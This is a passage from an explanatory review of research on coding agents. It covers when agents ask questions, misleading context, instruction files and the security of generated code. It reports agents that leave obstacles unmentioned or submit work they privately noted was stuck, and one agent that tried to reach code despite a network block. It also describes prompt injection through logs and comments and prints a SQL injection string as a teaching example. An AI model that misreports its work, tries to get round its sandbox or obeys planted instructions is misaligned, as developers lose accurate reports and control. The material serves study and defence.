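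GPT-3.5 also played the user and graded the questions. It had the original description and rated questions good if they recovered all the missing information, fair if they recovered only part of it, and bad if they were missing or irrelevant. Wu and Fard found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave high grades to responses with no question. They also built a routine, Okanagan, in which the model writes code, asks about it and then rewrites it. This raised the share of responses with questions by 58 points. The reported gain in Pass@1 is 8 points in the abstract and 15 in the introduction.

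For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students delete one to three pieces of information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. The students wrote one key question for each deletion and took its answer from the deleted text. In each of up to six rounds, the model must either ask exactly one question or return code. GPT-4o judges whether a question matches a key question, and its judgments agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). The model receives the deleted text if its question matches, and otherwise a reply that there is no ambiguity on that point.

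Fang and colleagues score the questions with the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), which rewards asking key questions early. For a task with K key questions and a model that asks n questions, h_i is 1 if question i is a new key question and 0 otherwise. TKQR is the sum of h_i / log₂(i + 1) over all n questions, divided by the highest possible sum for min(n, K) questions. For example, if a task has two key questions and the model asks an irrelevant question before both of them:

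```
score = 1/log2(3) + 1/log2(4) = 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13
ideal = 1/log2(2) + 1/log2(3) = 1.00 + 0.63 = 1.63
TKQR  = 1.13 / 1.63 = 0.69
```

A model that asks one of the two key questions and then writes code scores a perfect 1 on TKQR, although it never asks the other. TKQR therefore has to be read together with the number of questions. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | Pass@1, questions allowed | Pass@1, complete description |
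|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Most models asked too few questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked many that did not address the missing information. On tasks with one gap, the best model asked the key question 30% of the time. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. Models often asked about decimal places but rarely about rules for breaking ties. Turning on extended reasoning did not help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with it (0.24 per task).

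The loss in Pass@1 is harder to interpret. The two columns probably cover different sets of tasks, because scores such as 50.0% and 35.0% are impossible on 419 tasks, while all the scores in the last column fit a sample of 80. Some of the edited descriptions were also still complete. One asks for "one shortest palindrome" that begins with a given text. The students deleted only the example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The model returned ABCCBA, which is not the shortest, but this error was not a failure to ask for missing information.

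### Agents that can ask while they work

An agent in a real project can look for the missing fact itself before it asks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by cutting code and error messages. Agents then worked with the full issue, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user. The user was also GPT-4o, and it answered only from the full issue and a list of the files to change. If the answer wasn't there, it replied that it did not have the information.

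When the instructions required the models to ask questions, all six resolved significantly more issues than with the short text alone, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

When asking was optional, most models could not tell which issues were incomplete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and short issues, and told them either that they could ask if anything was unclear (neutral) or that asking was critical to success (strong). The table shows how often models failed to ask about short issues and how often they asked needlessly about full ones.

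| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger instructions made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, but they made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, which disadvantages agents that read the code before asking.

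*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits the job between two agents, one that watches for signs of missing information and one that reads and edits the code. On shortened SWE-bench Verified issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4%, against 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to Daniel Vaughan's article on the revised paper, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the same model resolved 54.8% when it could not ask and 70.4% when given the full issues. The 8.2-point gap between the pair and the single agent is larger than the 2 to 6 points by which repeated runs on this benchmark usually differ.

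The pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks. On the other 156 it solved 120, and the agent that could not ask solved 121, so not asking made almost no difference there. The figures imply that asking raised the number of solved tasks among the 344 from 153 to 227. The pair may have judged when to ask partly from memory, since models have seen many of these fixes in training.

Newer models did much worse when the gaps were harder to spot. In *HIL-BENCH*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues planted three to five blockers (missing, ambiguous or contradictory facts) in each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database-query tasks. They kept only tasks that models almost never passed by guessing. Agents could ask questions through a tool backed by Llama 3.3, which returned the missing fact if a question targeted a blocker and "irrelevant question" if not. The benchmark therefore treats a question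 as good only if it targets a listed blocker.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69.1% of the software tasks when given all the facts and 9.4% when it had to ask for them, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. Opus resolved 35% of the blockers and GPT-5.4 resolved 27%. The low pass rates exaggerate how often the agents failed to resolve blockers, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each blocker would clear all four in a task only 41% of the time.

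Most of the planted gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Opus resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. A round of questions before the agent starts would miss many of the gaps.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all ask the user questions, but Elfeki and colleagues note that agents rarely do so at the right time. They partly blame benchmarks that give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward of +0.3 for a question that finds a blocker, −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and a final bonus for the share of blockers found. Its pass rate rose from 1% to 7% on held-out software tasks and from 4% to 21% on database tasks, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

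### How simulated users differ from developers

The simulated developers in these experiments answer at once, know the answer or admit that they don't, and never change their minds. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played airline and shop customers on the same 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human behaviour, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-4o, the simulated user in *Ambig-SWE*, scored 71.2. Simulators gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

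The gap between real and simulated users in customer service also appears in coding chats. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, grouped 5,000 real conversations by user behaviour and did the same for simulated versions. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the best simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, differed from real users by about 0.25. The simulators were closer to real users in what they requested and what background they gave than in how they wrote. When an agent asks for a missing fact, the background matters most.

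Tests with simulated users therefore probably overstate the gains somewhat. Scripted answers understate them, because in *ClarifyCodeBench* and *HIL-BENCH* a sensible question that isn't on the benchmark's list gets a useless reply, whereas a real developer would probably answer it.

### Questions that waste the developer's time

In Edwards and Schuster's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.06 questions on each task where it asked any, or about 1,050 in total, and solved 74 additional tasks. That is about 14 questions per additional task solved. At six minutes per question, answering them would take 84 minutes, more than the 60 minutes for a wrong guess in the example above. If all the questions on a task arrived in one message that took six minutes to answer, the time per additional task solved would be about 28 minutes. But 42% of the questions came early in the work and 43% in the middle,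 so developers would be interrupted repeatedly. Kimi K2.6 asked about 3.6 times as many questions as Claude and ended with the same resolution rate of 69.4%.

Agents also ask about things they could look up. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek-V2 asked which files to change in 31% of its tasks, though it could have found them by reading the code. Its questions about implementation details were often too specific for the user to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking, and asked which files to change in 12% of tasks. It needed 4.03 questions per task to get about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder got with 6.02.

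Asking more often is a poor goal by itself. *CLEAT* (2026), which trained agents on general instructions rather than code, found that methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when a question was necessary.

### Written requirements, plans and tests

An agent can also fill the gaps from the project and write down what it concludes. In Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, the work has three stages:

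1. An agent explores the code and fills in a form with nine headings, including steps to reproduce, expected behaviour, root cause and the places to change.
2. Another agent writes a patch from the form, then tests whether it fixes the problem and leaves other behaviour intact. The test results serve as a grade for the form.
3. If the grade is poor, a third agent looks for the fault in the form and revises it.

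With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on three versions of SWE-bench, REAgent resolved 17.4% more issues on average than five other methods. One issue, about how the web framework Django handles compressed files ending in ".Z", did not name the encoding. An ordinary agent assumed it was "Z" and wrote a faulty patch, while REAgent's form contained the correct file type.

The method cannot recover a fact that only the developer knows. It also derives its tests from the form, so a misreading in the form can produce a patch and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong.

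An assistant can also show the developer a plan for approval. Codex's plan mode, for example, gathers context and proposes steps before it writes code. In the cost example, a plan works like a stated assumption that the developer sees before the work instead of after it, so a wrong guess takes less effort to correct. The developer still has to spend time reading the plan and notice the wrong line. Daniel Vaughan claims that plan mode recovers 80 percentage points of accuracy on ambiguous tasks, but that figure comes from ClarEval, a benchmark that compared ambiguous tasks (8.94% solved) with clarified ones (89.02%) and did not test plan mode.

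The developer and the agent can also agree on tests before the agent writes any code. The agent proposes a few, such as "posting an empty body returns status 400", and the developer accepts or rejects each. A yes or no takes less effort than an open answer, and an approved test gives the agent a sample input and output, the kind of detail that best protected models against gaps in a description. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that such workflows can burden users and should involve them only when necessary. As with a plan, the agent can propose tests only for cases it has thought of.

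### Obstacles that go unreported

Sometimes the gap is an obstacle the agent runs into during the work, such as a missing file or a test that won't start. The agent may work around it without telling the developer, who then mistakes an incomplete job for a finished one. In the cost example, this omission turns a 15-minute correction into a 60-minute one.

A model that stays silent may still have noticed the problem. Elfeki and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the database tasks. In 45% of the failures where the agent had strayed from what the user needed, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The share was still 40% when the agent had the tool for asking.

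In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar problem in its newest models. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its users and developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

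The remedy is easy to apply because it changes the text the harness supplies, not the model. It therefore does not automatically protect a team that uses these models through a different harness. That team can add its own instruction to end every job with a list of what the agent could not find, run or check. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol respond as they did in Codex, omissions should become rarer. The effect is worth testing on each model, though, because in *Ambig-SWE* the same encouragement to ask made some models more accurate and had no effect on another.

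## Outdated reports, broken code and misleading context

An agent that lacks a fact can look for it or ask the developer. Misleading context, such as an outdated design note, gives the agent a wrong answer, and an agent that trusts that answer has no reason to ask.

Agents often fail to check what they rely on. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents, found that unverified assumptions were the most common cause of decisive errors, accounting for 30.7% of them.

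### Bugs that someone has already fixed

A bug report goes out of date once somebody fixes the bug, and trackers contain many outdated reports because several people often report the same bug. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. They built FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 outdated reports, by choosing random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applying the accepted fix to the code beforehand. The scoring counts any change to the program as a failure but ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation.

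The agents could run the code without any setup, and the newest entry in the project's version history was the fix. Even under these favourable conditions, the five models changed the program in 35% to 65% of the tasks. In the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits, it fixed a problem similar to the reported one 87% of the time and made a change with no effect 47% of the time, sometimes doing both. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

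The wording of the instruction mattered far more. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four wordings on two models. The table shows how often the agent correctly left the program unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
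| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug changed their behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 tried to trigger the bug before editing in 70% of runs, up from 42.5%, and stated more often that the bug was already fixed (79.5%, up from 68%). But it edited the code as often as before. The third instruction is to fix the issue, and an agent that finds nothing to fix can obey only by changing something.

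The fourth instruction lists making no change as a correct result. Sonnet 4.6 stated that the bug was already fixed about as often with this instruction as with the third (81%), but it left the code alone much more often. The gain therefore came mostly from permission to stop rather than better detection. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the tendency to edit to training, in which most tasks require a change. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training.

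The fourth instruction also worked when the agents had no version history and had to set up the project themselves. In this setup, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 50.0% of tasks when given only the report and in 72.9% when also given the instruction. The instruction did not lower either model's resolution rate on ordinary tasks, where the bug was still present.

The fourth instruction made agents worse at finishing incomplete repairs. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues started the agent from code containing a faulty patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth instruction, the shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

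Agents thus left half-fixed code alone about as often as fully fixed code. The two sets contain different tasks, but the similar rates suggest that the agents reacted to signs of a recent fix rather than to whether the bug was gone. The instruction prevented few repairs, because the agents made few without it. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the half-fixed tasks without the instruction and 6.0% with it, compared with 27.3% when the same tasks started from the original code. A greater danger is that the agent reports the bug as gone and a maintainer closes the ticket. Before closing it, the maintainer could ask for the command the agent ran and its output.

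### Buggy code in the project

A bug in existing code misleads a model that treats it as an example to follow. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a single bug in half-written code. They took solutions to HumanEval problems, reversed one operator, such as changing a plus to a minus, and cut the program off at a later line. One function checks whether a running balance falls below zero. After the reversal, the amounts 1 and 2 lowered the balance instead of raising it, and the function the model completed gave the wrong answer.

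CodeGen-2B, a small model of the time, completed 54.9% of the programs correctly from the original beginnings, 3.1% from the faulty ones, and 9.3% with no beginning at all, so it did worse with faulty code than with none. These models only added text after the fault, whereas a current agent can go back and change the faulty line if it notices the problem.

Newer models still copy bugs. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) examined 1,250 failed attempts to adapt existing code to a new setting. In nearly 60% of these failures, the model overlooked the bug and reproduced it. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor on files with faulty code that a developer had commented out. The assistants produced more defective code, up to 58%, and an explicit instruction to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by no more than 22%.

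The best evidence on leading agents concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. They deleted code at the site of a known memory flaw and had agents rewrite it from a short description. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe, for example because it checked that data fit into the memory reserved for it. In the other, the similar code was mostly unsafe. Sun and colleagues then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the flaw.

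All five agents wrote less secure code when similar code around it was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of runs when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it was unsafe. Across the five agents, the gap between the two conditions ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4.

The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need the existing code. In 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application in a project that already contained finished, unrelated ones. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

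The 35-point gap probably overstates the effect on an average change. Sun and colleagues picked tasks with a close match elsewhere in the project, and a text search found possible matches for only 253 of 804 candidates. They also counted rewritten code as functional if the project compiled, so some of the "secure" code may not work correctly.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to look for bugs in flawed code they had written, the models named the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in 11.8% of its final messages on flawed code, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. Asking for a separate review is therefore an easy precaution, but its rate of false alarms is unknown because the reviews covered only code that contained the flaw.

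Instructions changed how much agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap between safe and unsafe surroundings to 39–55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. But the warning about bugs also made agents copy less from good examples in the web tasks, so it seems to have lowered their reliance on existing code in general.

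### Logs, error traces and long inputs

Partially structured input such as the nightly-import ticket usually includes part of a log. In *LogDx-CI*, Oin (2026) tested how the choice of that part affects a model's diagnosis, using 35 real logs from failed automated builds on GitHub. The logs ranged from 27 lines to more than 200,000. Three models each gave a single answer based on the full log or a shortened version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked as a small agent that could search the full log. The score combines, among other things, the error type, evidence and files the model named, with a deduction for confident mistakes.

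| What the model received | Single answer | With tools to search the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Lines that match error patterns | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Matching lines, or the last 200 if there are too many | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Heavily compressed log | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The full log did badly because many logs were so long that the models gave no diagnosis. Heavy compression did worse and led to a confident wrong answer in 13% of cases. Search tools made up for most of the difference, but the agent needed 2.6 searches per case with the compressed log, compared with one with the best filter. The study is small and has a single author, who checked reference diagnoses drafted by a model, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

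When a developer pastes the last lines of a log into a chat, the model gives a single answer based on only those lines. An agent given the location of the complete file can search it for whatever the pasted part leaves out, such as the first of two error traces.

Detailed reports may also help agents, but the evidence is old and indirect. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped the issues in SWE-bench Verified by length and compared how often three tools based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved them. The tools did best on the shortest issues and worse as length increased towards 500 tokens, but improved again on the longest. Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the error logs, code and steps in long issues. They did not vary the length of any single issue, so the pattern could also come from differences between the bugs.

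Irrelevant material can lower success even when all of it is true. In 61 of the 177 comparisons in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), a larger amount of context gave worse results than a smaller one. In one case, the extra files led the model to edit an unrelated library file. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 64,000-token prompts that included all the relevant files. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Larger models may do better.

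Two studies reached different results on shortening the input. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared methods on 300 issues under the same length limit, and a few complete files led to more fixes than shortened text or retrieved fragments. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, found that compressed context worked as well as whole files while using a third of the tokens, but the model was told where to make the change. In *Skip the Compressor*, retrieval often missed the files that needed editing, and shortening altered text that the patch had to quote exactly. Cutting context is therefore fairly safe once the location of the bug is known, but risky before that.

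The format of a request matters less than its content. *PromptResponse* (2026) rewrote HumanEval tasks in JSON, Markdown and YAML, which improved correctness slightly at best. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave one model the same requirements as JSON and as prose and found no significant difference in correctness. Both studies used complete, well-formed text, so they do not cover input such as a configuration file that breaks off in the middle of a setting. They still suggest that developers gain less from converting a ticket into a tidy format than from adding a missing fact.

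### Project instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are meant to prevent misunderstandings. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help agents resolve issues. Four combinations of agent and model worked on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents had no file, a model-generated file or, on the new tasks, the developers' file.

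Generated files lowered the resolution rate by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant. Costs rose by 20% to 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files. The agents did follow the instructions. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. But overviews of the codebase, which most generated files contained, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

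Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed even a large effect. With one file, Claude Code ran the full test suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, apparently because the file included a warning that the suite takes more than 20 minutes. That result comes from only five tasks.

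By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 20% fewer output tokens on average and a 29% shorter median run time with the file. The studies used different projects, agents and efficiency measures, so a file may save work in one project and add work in another.

Passing tests is also a narrow measure of a file's value, because some files, like RepoNorm's output, may mainly help agents follow conventions that the tests do not check. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent cannot find elsewhere in the project. That would include the warning about a slow test suite but not a list of folders.

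Instruction files also go out of date. A survey cited in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) flagged instruction files in 23% of 356 projects for referring to code that no longer exists. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another, for example `print` versus a logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

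The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness delivers the two sources. The file reaches the model as a user instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, and models are trained to rank instructions higher.

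Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, which applies to all projects. The sentence instructed the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed.

The sentence works only if the code is right, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team has just decided to switch to logging, its file is correct but its code is outdated, so the sentence would steer agents back to the old practice. The sentence also resembles the instruction to follow existing style that made agents copy more vulnerabilities in experiments by Sun and colleagues. Limiting the sentence to naming and similar conventions might avoid this problem, but Xu and Wu did not test that.

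An outdated path or command is easier to detect, because it fails when an agent tries it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real examples of outdated instructions in 732 runs of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the outdated line was kept, corrected or removed. They used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never used an outdated file location, which their tasks did not require.

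The test command caused the most trouble because it failed but appeared to succeed. The tests had moved to another folder, so the command ran none. The agents had shortened its output with `tail` or `head`, so the shell reported that program's success instead of the test program's error. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its fix therefore ran no tests. It noticed and recovered, which took about two extra steps per run.

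Agents acted on the outdated line in 133 runs and told the user about it in only 21 of them. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same mistake. Correcting the line prevented every use of the old path. Deleting it prevented most, but Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and needed as many steps as with the wrong command.

### Planted instructions

Unlike outdated notes and copied bugs, which mislead agents by accident, prompt injection is deliberate. Someone places text in an issue, a file or a web page, and the model follows it as a command the developer never gave. In the nightly-import ticket, for example, an attacker could add a line to the pasted log instructing the assistant to weaken a password check while it fixes the crash. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) describes the same risk for code comments, pasted snippets and retrieved examples.

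A language model cannot reliably separate such text from the developer's request because both reach it in one sequence of tokens. The harness marks which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and training makes models favour the user's parts, but no rule in the software enforces this preference.

Coding agents also have to act on text from outside, such as a bug report that gives the command that triggers a crash, or an error message that may suggest a repair. An agent that ignored every suggestion in its input would be safer but could hardly debug anything. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examined 150 widely used servers that give agents access to tools. Of their 3,001 error messages, 949 suggest a next step. The servers' programmers wrote these suggestions in good faith for human developers, but they can still mislead an agent.

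Ranking instructions more strictly above tool output protects agents against commands hidden in logs, but according to Xu and Wu it also makes them obey an outdated AGENTS.md. It also gives attackers a reason to target that file, since a harmful line in it would rank as an instruction. Attackers may not need a command at all. Sun and colleagues note that planted vulnerable code would exploit the copying they measured.

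Restrictions on an agent's environment do not depend on the model's judgement. In the C and C++ experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original code in half of its runs, and every attempt failed because the container had no network access. Blocking network access would also stop an agent from sending a company's files to an attacker, but not from writing a planted flaw into a patch.

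## Insecure code from ordinary requests

A clear, correctly spelled request with no misleading context can still lead to code that an attacker can exploit. Developers seldom mention security when they ask for a feature, and the tests for that feature seldom cover it. For many features, an insecure program can do everything the request asks and pass those tests. If all of this is true, neither the request nor the tests favour a secure program over an insecure one, and the outcome depends on what the model tends to write and on the existing code in the project.

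Developers usually write too little in their requests to say much about security. Most of the real requests that Kim and colleagues examined contained only a problem or the name of a feature. Some of those problems may have been security bugs, but a request that only names a feature includes nothing about attackers.

Functional tests can miss vulnerabilities in real projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features from open-source Python projects that a human developer first wrote with a vulnerability and someone later repaired. They kept a feature only if the vulnerable version passed the project's functional tests and failed the tests that came with the repair. Because the cases were selected this way, they don't show how often functional tests miss vulnerabilities.

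### A query that works and is unsafe

Suppose a developer asks for "a function that returns a customer's imports by name". Here are two answers in Python:

```
# Unsafe: joins the name into the text of the query
def find_imports(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM imports WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Safe: passes the name to the database separately
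def find_imports(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM imports WHERE customer = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

For the name Acme, both functions return Acme's imports, so both pass a test that checks this. But in the unsafe function, the database cannot tell where the name ends and the command continues. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` into the search field produces this query:

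```
SELECT * FROM imports WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition after OR is true for every row, so the visitor receives the imports of all customers. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The safe function treats the same text as a customer name and finds no match. A test with the name O'Brien would expose the unsafe function by accident, because the apostrophe breaks the query and causes a database error, but someone has to think of including such a name.

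Security is therefore in effect an unstated requirement, like the choice between returning status 400 and importing zero records. But almost no developer wants the unsafe query, so the agent has no reason to ask and can write the safe one by default.

Other security requirements depend on a decision that the agent cannot guess. Both functions return Acme's imports to anyone who calls them, and the user did not specify whether one customer may look up another's imports. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on such an unstated policy.

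### Two early studies

In 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in security-relevant situations and found that about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Sun and colleagues note that the study also found that placing a secure or a vulnerable function in the prompt changed how secure Copilot's code was. This was an early sign of the copying that they measured in current agents.

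In a 2023 experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the rates are out of date. The finding about confidence may have held up better, because it concerns people. A developer who believes the code is safe will not add the missing requirement or write the missing test.

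### Veracode's test series

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has tested new models repeatedly since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes tests in which each model completes 80 functions, five for every combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. A comment describes what each function should do without mentioning security, and a programmer could write each function safely or unsafely. Veracode's scanner then examines the code without running it.

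The four flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography (outdated methods of encryption), cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a program inserts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, and other people's browsers run it as code. In log injection, a program writes a visitor's text to a log without filtering it. For example, a file name that contains a line break could add a false line such as "import succeeded" to the nightly log.

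Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that the average share of secure answers was 55% when the series began, 55% in the spring of 2026 and 56% in July. It rose to 62% in the October update, according to Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The table shows the percentage of secure answers, and its last row is the unweighted average of the four kinds of flaw.

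| Kind of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| Average of the four rows | 49 | 49 | 50.4 |

Models therefore mostly avoid the unsafe query in the example above. Veracode attributes the divide to how much of the program a model has to understand. A query built from joined strings is a familiar pattern a model can recognise within a few lines. To prevent log injection, a model has to follow a visitor's text through several functions to the log. This explanation fits the four rows, but four kinds of flaw are too few to test it.

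The four rows do not average to the overall rate, as Vonk noticed for October. They should if they covered the same models, because every combination has five tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) has a similar mismatch. Large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51% in July, all below the overall 56%, which is impossible for a single set of models. The breakdowns may include older models that the headline figure leaves out. If so, they understate the progress of the newest models, and the nearly flat rows do not show where the six-point gain came from.

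Part of the gain may also come from the choice of models, since Veracode tested 11 in July and 18 in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared first place in October with 73%. Veracode (2026) called this a record, up from 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The best score has therefore risen by only one point in a year, which is well within the standard error of about five points for one model's score on 80 tasks (the square root of 0.73 × 0.27 / 80).

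Veracode contrasts its security rates with the share of programs that compile, meaning they have no syntax errors, which is nearly 100%. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the series does not measure how much working code is insecure. The series also tests models without tools, whereas an agent can read the rest of the project and run its code.

### Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities

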